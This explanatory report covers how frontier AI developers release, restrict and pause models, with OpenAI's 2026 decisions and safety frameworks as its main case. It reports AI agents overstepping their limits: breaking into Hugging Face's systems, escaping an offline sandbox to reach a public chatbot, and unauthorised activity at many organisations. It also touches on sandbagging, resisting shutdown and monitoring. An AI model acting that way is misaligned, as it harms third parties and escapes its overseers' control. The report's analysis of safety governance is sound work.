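# Commercial release and safety pauses for frontier AI: how developers decide who gets access, and when

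## What releasing, restricting and pausing a frontier model mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and for each new one they have to decide who may use it, when, and with which abilities enabled. They may choose broad release, which opens the model to the general public or to any paying customer, or staged access, which gives it to selected users first and to others later. They may also keep the model to themselves or pause work on it.

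On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach Critical, the top level of dangerous cyber capability in its own rules. On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the newer model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The two decisions can be consistent because models can be dangerous in different ways, and a developer can hold a model back at more than one point.

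### The stages of a model's life

Developers start with pre-training, in which they run a neural network over a very large body of text and adjust its numerical parameters, or weights, until it predicts the next word well. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 was trained this way on 40 gigabytes of internet text. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much RL now involves agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line.

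A developer can decline to start a training run, halt one, or cut off its internet connection. Halting is easy to reverse, because the developer saves copies of the weights during training and can continue from the last one. But no later decision about the model can undo what an agent has already done on someone else's computer. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

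The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. The developer can withhold the model until it passes a test. OpenAI, for example, introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before internal use. The developer can also switch off a model already in internal use, but this doesn't undo what the model has done in the meantime.

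The first stage of release outside the developer is a preview for partners. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on its first day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer can end a partner's access as long as the weights stay on servers it controls, but weights sometimes leak during a preview. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights afterwards, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

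Broad release increases the number of users by orders of magnitude, but the developer still runs the model and can filter requests, close accounts or withdraw the product. Customers keep whatever they have already made with it, including any harmful code. The last step is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, and the developer cannot recall it. Most commercial frontier models never reach this step.

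### Four decisions that people call a pause

The word "pause" turns up in coverage of at least four different decisions, and in 2026 OpenAI took all four.

OpenAI paused some frontier training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test in July. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August both the pause and a shift of resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered only "certain frontier training" and lasted two weeks, after which smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. Larger reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI restarted the biggest on 28 August.

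OpenAI's pause applied to its internal use of models. On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI had meant to work offline exploited a configuration error during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and tool-using inference (running a model with tools) for its most capable models. Reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

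OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's headline also calls that decision a pause, but the 20 September incident involved a different model. Holding back a release does not by itself stop anything inside the company, and OpenAI restarted its frontier training three days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers in September with some abilities withheld. It reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, and access for more defenders was to follow through a programme named Daybreak Blue.

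These decisions can be in effect at the same time, so saying only that a company "has paused" is close to useless. OpenAI's online release list shows two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September and another, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, both dates within the 11 days. Someone who followed only the product announcements would have thought the company was speeding up.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a pause in training or internal use. The dates above come from OpenAI, which publicly described the October restart on the 23rd, about three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups said they had not verified the fixes.

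### Misuse and misalignment

The effect of a restriction depends on whether it is meant to prevent misuse or misalignment. Misuse is a person using the model to cause harm, such as a criminal asking it for a working attack on a hospital network. Misalignment is a model acting against its developer's or user's intentions without anyone asking it to. *Path to Astra* treats the two as separate routes to serious cyber harm and assigns protections to each.

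To prevent misuse, a developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters what users type, and watches accounts for patterns of abuse. It can also limit the riskiest abilities to users whose identity and purpose it has verified. Verification does very little to prevent harm from misalignment, because an agent given a routine task by an honest engineer at a well-vetted bank may still delete files or enter systems that nobody authorised it to touch. Developers guard against this by training the model to respect limits, isolating it from the internet, and using monitors that read its reasoning and stop it when it oversteps.

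A model that does exactly what its user wants is also useful to criminals, so making models more obedient does not by itself reduce misuse.

Misuse by the public begins when the public gets access, so delaying a release postpones it. Misalignment can cause harm before release, during training or internal use, and OpenAI accepts that this risk applies as much to internal development as to external deployment. The distinction helps explain OpenAI's September decisions. The company limited access to GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities mainly because of what malicious users might do with them, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model did in tests without being asked.

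### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

The first developer to release a language model in steps did so because it worried about misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. It published only a small version, with 117 million parameters (later recounted as 124 million), and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) described this as the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret on safety grounds.

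OpenAI conceded from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Many machine-learning researchers were unimpressed by OpenAI's decision. Some suspected a publicity stunt, and others objected that they could not verify results from a model they could not run. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that the decision "slows down the research community without actually having a real long-term safety impact". Anima Anandkumar, of Caltech and Nvidia, thought the risks were still very far off. Jeremy Howard, a founder of Fast.ai, supported the decision but thought OpenAI had communicated it badly. The reaction among people who worked on AI policy was largely positive, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

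In May 2019 OpenAI named its approach "staged release" and published the next larger model, with 355 million parameters by the later count. It released a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, describes the gaps as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. For the May decision, OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others would replicate it, what misuse had appeared and the demand for beneficial uses.

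Other groups soon rebuilt GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. One independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's plan, but kept it private after talking to the company and other researchers. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged release for their own models.

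When OpenAI released the full model, it reported what it had learned. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May one, so the last step added little persuasive power. A team at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

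The absence of visible misuse is hard to interpret. It fits Bowman's view that withholding the model achieved nothing, but it fits equally well with the view that nine months of caution were a small sacrifice to guard against an unknown risk. Larger language models had also appeared elsewhere before November, so the final release added little to what a determined person could obtain. The episode showed that a developer could release a model in steps and that others would sometimes go along with it, but it could not show that the steps prevented any harm.

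### From published weights to an API

Each step of GPT-2's release was permanent. If serious misuse had appeared after August, OpenAI could have withheld the last version but not recovered the earlier ones.

In June 2020 OpenAI offered access to its next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API) instead. A customer's software sends text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receives text back, so the weights never leave the company. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Selling access would help pay for its research. An API would bring the models to smaller businesses, since few organisations could run models that large themselves. The company could also respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access at any time.

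OpenAI's API started as a private beta for approved customers. Before an application could go live, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended it was and who would use it. The company also promised to cut off uses such as harassment and spam. OpenAI had staged the release of GPT-2 by giving everyone progressively larger models. An API let it offer one model to progressively more people instead, and withdraw access later if needed.

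In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found state-backed hacking groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their operations. It argued that if the weights had been published, the same groups could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with OpenAI. The argument is sound, but it applies only to abusers the developer detects. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer the API, which it had listed first in 2020, so we can infer little from the choice alone about how much safety influenced it.

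When OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025, it planned to release a model in June but first postponed it for a research reason, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as "something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*, 2025). In July, about a week before the new launch date, Altman postponed it again for additional safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2025). Aidan Clark, who led the research, also said that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

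OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*), after a safety delay of less than four weeks. The developer of an open-weight model has to finish its checks before release, because users who hold the weights can often remove the safeguards and don't have to install a corrected version. If a developer hosts the model itself, it can add a filter the same day it finds a flaw.

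### How access earns money, and what delay costs

AI developers earn money from a hosted model in two main ways. They sell subscriptions to individuals and companies, and they charge software developers for each token (a fragment of text roughly the size of a short word) sent to the model or received from it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language trade report, gives the November 2026 prices for OpenAI's two leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. An agent that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost its user $12 on Astra and $3 on Sol, before any discount for repeated input.

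The developer pays for training and testing long before a model earns any revenue, and an unreleased model earns none. Models also become outdated quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra went on sale, so a delay of a month or two can use up most of the time a model would have been its developer's best product. Customers may also go to a rival during the delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a "heated battle" for business customers.

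A partial restriction costs a developer less than a full pause because it can keep selling other models. While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept selling GPT-6 Astra. The day after the Astra announcement, it also released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, advertising "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's token prices. Safeguards on a released model also have drawbacks. OpenAI monitors all tool-using work that customers do with Astra, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and it warned customers that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

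Investors add to the pressure. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from going public.

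## The written criteria for release

Delay costs money, so a developer that decides each release case by case will usually find a reason to go ahead. Several developers have instead published rules in advance, stating which abilities would make them hold a model back and under what conditions they would then release it. OpenAI applied its rules to Astra in the summer of 2026, so there is a recent record of how they worked under pressure.

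### From evaluation to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document first published in December 2023. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other safeguards.

OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, including work on the system's own capabilities. An ability must meet five conditions before OpenAI tracks it. It must be measurable and have a plausible path to harm, and the harm must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as new if nobody could have caused it in the same way or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also studies some abilities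 it doesn't yet track, including whether a system can act alone over long periods, copy itself and resist shutdown, or sandbag, which means behaving differently in a safety test than in real use.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. It does the same for agents that only its own staff will use, if they are a big enough step forward, and for major changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available software around it, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the model.

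The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, weighing the quality of the tests and any other evidence as well as the scores. It can also ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or expert red-teaming, in which specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a report on safeguards. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to a protection, and give evidence that the protection works. To address misuse, OpenAI can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to jailbreak it, that monitors will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access, which is the argument behind staged access for verified users. To address misalignment, OpenAI can argue that the model can't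 act alone, has good values, follows instructions, works under reliable oversight, or lacks the permissions it would need to do harm.

The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, taking into account what rivals have already released. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose narrower access or stronger safeguards. It aims to keep its demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

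OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote, although the company promises to bring in outside testers for some models when suitable testers are available. For major releases, it also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, with any redactions it thinks necessary.

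### Why Critical covers development as well as release

A model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing danger. For example, it could give a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. It could also automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model is rated Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

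In cybersecurity a model can become Critical in either of two ways:

- Equipped with tools, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

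OpenAI may train a High model before its safeguards against misuse are ready, because most of the added danger comes from people who don't have access yet. Those safeguards must be in place before deployment. OpenAI must still meet a set standard of security during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale.

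A Critical model could do catastrophic damage even if OpenAI never released it. Someone could steal it, a malicious insider could use it, or it could attack OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three tracked abilities, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

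In 2025 OpenAI had not specified safeguards for Critical models. Its detailed examples were for High models, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework and promised to revise the framework. Two weeks later it designated Astra as Critical, and two days after that it began the release. It appears not to have published a revised framework before then.

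Whether OpenAI kept to its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. By 1 September it had described stricter isolation, network limits and monitoring for work on Astra, and had paused the Astra work that did not yet comply. If those controls count as the Critical standard, the rule allowed development to continue. A stricter reader could argue that the standard belonged in the framework, where outsiders could compare it with the company's conduct, and that development should have stopped until OpenAI added it. The wording of version 2 supports both readings, and this ambiguity weakens its most important rule.

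### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

The framework by default places the burden of proof on whoever thinks a model is dangerous. If a model scores below the levels fixed in advance, the SAG may conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold and recommend no further action.

OpenAI moved that burden in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company launched as High in cybersecurity, a rating it applied as a precaution. A High rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards but doesn't forbid release. If OpenAI wrongly rates a model High, it spends money on safeguards and probably annoys some legitimate users, but if it wrongly rates one lower, it may give a powerful attack tool to anyone with an account. The second mistake is much worse, so it makes sense to apply the safeguards first and settle the rating later.

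The same reasoning is harder to follow at Critical, where the rule is to halt. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the assessments of experts. It paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements but continued other development of the model. It also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent and said it would work with government agencies and outside safety groups on further tests. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later.

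When tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, it is sensible to be cautious when in doubt. But version 2 does not state how much doubt triggers the precaution. The nearest thing is OpenAI's promise to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and "likely" is a much stricter condition than "possible". Nobody can entirely rule out an ability they have failed to find, so a literal reading of the precaution would put every new model in the higher class. In practice OpenAI has to judge when a doubt is serious. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, as High and not Critical, and outsiders have little evidence of how close that call was.

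### The rules at Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind uses "critical" more broadly than OpenAI does. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. This is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one.

When a model reaches such a level, Google reviews a safety case before launching the model outside the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. In Google's version, staff must show how they have reduced the risks to "manageable levels".

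In 2025 Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research to a potentially destabilising degree. The reasons, according to Flynn and colleagues, are that such a model might take harmful actions that nobody directed, and that developers would probably build it into their own work on AI. Google also added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, meaning the power to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings.

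Version 3.1, from April 2026, added an earlier stage of warning. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, Google now assesses and mitigates some risks when they are significant but not yet critical, at what it calls Tracked Capability Levels. Google also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

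The 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans* lists who approves such decisions. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to make an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals, identifying the most immediate risks and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

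Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. The new version relies on Risk Reports, where the company assesses the dangers of its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, where it sets out the protections it plans to build. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed the five conditions for tracking an ability.

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that all three included conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's protections could not manage the risks. The table lists the main rules at OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic's 2025 rule on misalignment for comparison.

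| Rule | What triggers a restriction | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An ability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment | Chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's advice; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, Critical | An ability that brings a new kind of threat with no ready precedent | Safeguards that meet a Critical standard during development as well as before release | Chief executive or a delegate, on the SAG's advice; the board can reverse the decision |
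| Google, Critical Capability Levels | An ability that may heighten the risk of severe harm if unmitigated | A safety case review before external launch | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Google, Critical Capability Levels for AI research | An ability to speed up AI research to potentially destabilising levels | A safety case review before external launch and before large-scale internal use | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
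| Anthropic, 2025 policy (since replaced) | Risks from models pursuing misaligned goals | An affirmative case that the company has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Anthropic, with high-risk cases going to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Under every one of these rules the developer assesses its own model and then decides whether its own protections are good enough.

### What OpenAI added after the summer of 2026

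For models below the Critical threshold, the requirements in OpenAI's 2025 framework applied mostly at release. After the Hugging Face breach in July, the company began to set more conditions for training and internal use.

The August conditions expanded OpenAI's monitoring, which had previously concentrated on internal deployment and frontier training runs and had not covered all work in which models used tools. OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as its Sol models, and for every use of Astra with tools. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof again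 falls on those who want to continue. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI extended the idea of a safety case from release to training. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for these documents covered technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

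The proposal was more modest than its title suggests. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, called its guidelines initial, and was still working on a framework to formalize them. It also accepted that it would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of ability. Training is a further difficulty because a safety case for a training run has to cover abilities that the model doesn't have yet, whereas staff can test a finished model before release. OpenAI resumed its reinforcement learning three days after publishing the guidelines.

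OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also sets separate requirements for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving from one stage to the next, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards around it.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what a model can reach. It has concluded that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, because it can't yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. Staff must also be able to stop a model quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, they can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of giving the order.

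During internal deployment, employees can give the model access to more of the internet and to the company's code and Slack messages, so a mistake can do more damage. OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools, in particular for attempts to bypass security limits and for leaks of sensitive information.

As access widens to outside users, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the system, because the model can no longer do useful work in a closed environment. The company must therefore collect better evidence of alignment at each step, and it admits that this slows its releases.

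The company was less definite about who checks the reviews. It wrote that the SAG "may" review its decisions at each stage and that the board committee may oversee them. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviews every deployment within its scope.

### Measurable terms and matters of judgement

Some of the criteria are specific enough to check. OpenAI would rate a model Critical in self-improvement if, for several months, it brought about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks. It would also rate a superhuman AI research scientist Critical, though that is harder to define. The monitoring deadlines are also precise, so an outsider with access to the company's logs could establish whether staff paused a suspicious run in time.

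The cyber thresholds are harder to apply. Testers can count the working exploits a model produces, but someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many" and which ones count as hardened. Paraphrasing can also loosen the criteria. When OpenAI designated Astra, it explained that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase is "without human intervention", which is a stronger condition because a person could intervene once or twice without guiding each step.

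Applying the criteria is mostly a matter of judging what "sufficiently minimize" means. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the High standard "super vague". The reviewer pointed out that anyone would want risk sufficiently minimised at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't specify how much protection is enough. The reviewer thought the suggested safeguards against misuse were heading in the right direction but found some of those against misalignment worrying. For both, the reviewer found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

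OpenAI lists ways to test a safeguard, such as measuring how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, but it calls the lists illustrative and gives no success rate at which a safeguard fails. The company commits to setting a pass mark for each safeguard when it prepares a deployment. That is better than having no pass mark, but OpenAI chooses the mark itself, at a time when it wants to launch.

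OpenAI's first framework had a simpler test. As METR quoted it, OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and could further develop only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI got these scores by rerunning the ability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. It later dropped that method as flawed, with good reason, since a model that refuses a tester's direct request may still give way to a jailbreak. One advantage of the old test was that a bad score could block a release by itself, whereas under the 2025 rules a group of people has to decide that the evidence isn't good enough.

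OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it didn't meet the bar for staying within its scope and authorisation. Under the 2025 framework, one argument OpenAI can make for a model's safety is that it reliably follows instructions, and it can support this with large-scale testing in realistic settings. The framework doesn't specify how often a model may overstep, so outsiders can't tell from it where the bar was or how far the model fell short. The decision may well have been right, but the framework would also have allowed OpenAI to release the model.

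Even a precise threshold depends on tests that can detect the relevant problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, so the company paused access and then used the failures to build new evaluations. This is a sensible way to improve the tests, but it means that staff were using the model before the company had a test for those problems.

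Critics also dispute which risks belong on the list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unpersuasive, because a risk that needs a response from society may also need one from the developer. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for manipulation. OpenAI has since addressed the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced in May 2026 to meet its legal duties and which covers harmful manipulation, but it still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

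The rules also need people to apply them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give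 evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo will examine four unusually concrete claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An assessor can find evidence against any of these more easily than against a claim that OpenAI has sufficiently minimised a risk. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

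## The case for broad access

OpenAI promised to spread AI widely before it wrote any rules for holding models back. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". In its Charter, OpenAI commits to use any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

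OpenAI's leaders defend broad release with arguments about benefits, learning and power, and they tend to combine them. Each needs its own evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting the others.

### Who benefits

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI aims to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and his colleague Jakub Pachocki (2026) compared AI to the electrification of rural America. They observed that electric light came first and that larger changes followed as more people found uses for the power. If the best uses of a technology are that hard to foresee, a developer who picks the users in advance will probably miss many of those uses.

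People who defend releasing a particular model now have to show what would be lost by waiting, not just that AI is useful. Those who can't get the newest model usually have the previous one, so during a delay they miss only the newer model's improvements. These might matter a lot to a scientist whose problem only the newest model can solve, and hardly at all to someone drafting letters. People can also benefit from a model they never use, for example if researchers discover a medicine with it.

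Release also does little for people who can't afford the product. OpenAI wrote, when it proposed changing its corporate structure, that it could not supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted. It estimated that making its services "broadly available to all of humanity" would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions. For many people, price and computing capacity probably limit access more than any safety rule.

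### What a developer and society learn

OpenAI calls its strategy iterative deployment. The company releases each more capable system in turn, watches what happens and adjusts. Altman now calls the fear of publishing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but says it led OpenAI to this strategy, which he considers one of the most important things the company has figured out.

Part of the argument is that society needs practice living with AI. Altman believes people have to understand each level of AI capability and work out how to live with it, and that they can't do this without experiencing it. He and Pachocki compare AI to cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies also introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. Altman repeated the point on a podcast in August, predicting that "society and the model will evolve together", according to TechRadar's *The right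 approach is for people to deeply control the future*.

To support this claim, OpenAI would need evidence that institutions use the time between releases, for instance that software makers patch faster or banks strengthen their checks, and that they have enough of it. Altman concedes that adaptation "requires time", yet OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first rated Critical in September. Many regulators and hospitals would struggle to change their procedures that quickly. If anything, iterative deployment supports releasing models in small steps with long gaps between them. Altman and Pachocki come close to accepting this when they call for an international organisation that could slow frontier development while society catches up.

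The other part of the argument is that real use reveals faults that tests miss, and the evidence for this is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests that OpenAI built from difficult conversations with its existing models, after those models had come close to the top scores on older tests. For cybersecurity, OpenAI built test environments from records of real use and found them much more realistic than the ones it had invented. People's use of each release therefore gives developers material for testing the next.

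That shows release is useful for safety work, but not that it has to be broad. A few thousand verified users might have found most of the same faults. The best reason to doubt this is that vetting keeps out hostile and eccentric users, who are the most likely to find new jailbreaks. Developers could settle the matter by comparing the faults they find during limited previews with those they find only after opening a model to everyone. OpenAI has the data to do this.

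### Who holds power

Altman contrasts a future in which "a small handful of companies" use and control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised. He and Pachocki argue that widely shared power makes societies more resilient and free, while concentrated power makes them fragile. On this view, staged access has a drawback even if it prevents some misuse, because the governments and large firms that get the best models first may pull ahead of everyone else and may want to keep the arrangement. In the August podcast, Altman criticised people so worried about the risks that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

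The strength of this argument depends on whom a restriction excludes, what advantage those with access gain, and how long that advantage lasts. A three-week lead in finding software flaws is less of a concern than a permanent lead in every field.

OpenAI's version of the argument also has a difficulty, because customers of a hosted model can use it but don't control it. OpenAI sets the price, decides what the model refuses and can close accounts, and it has defended this control as its means of stopping misuse. Releasing a hosted model broadly lets more people benefit from it but leaves the most important power with the company. A developer whose main concern was preventing concentrated power would publish the weights, which OpenAI does not do with its frontier models.

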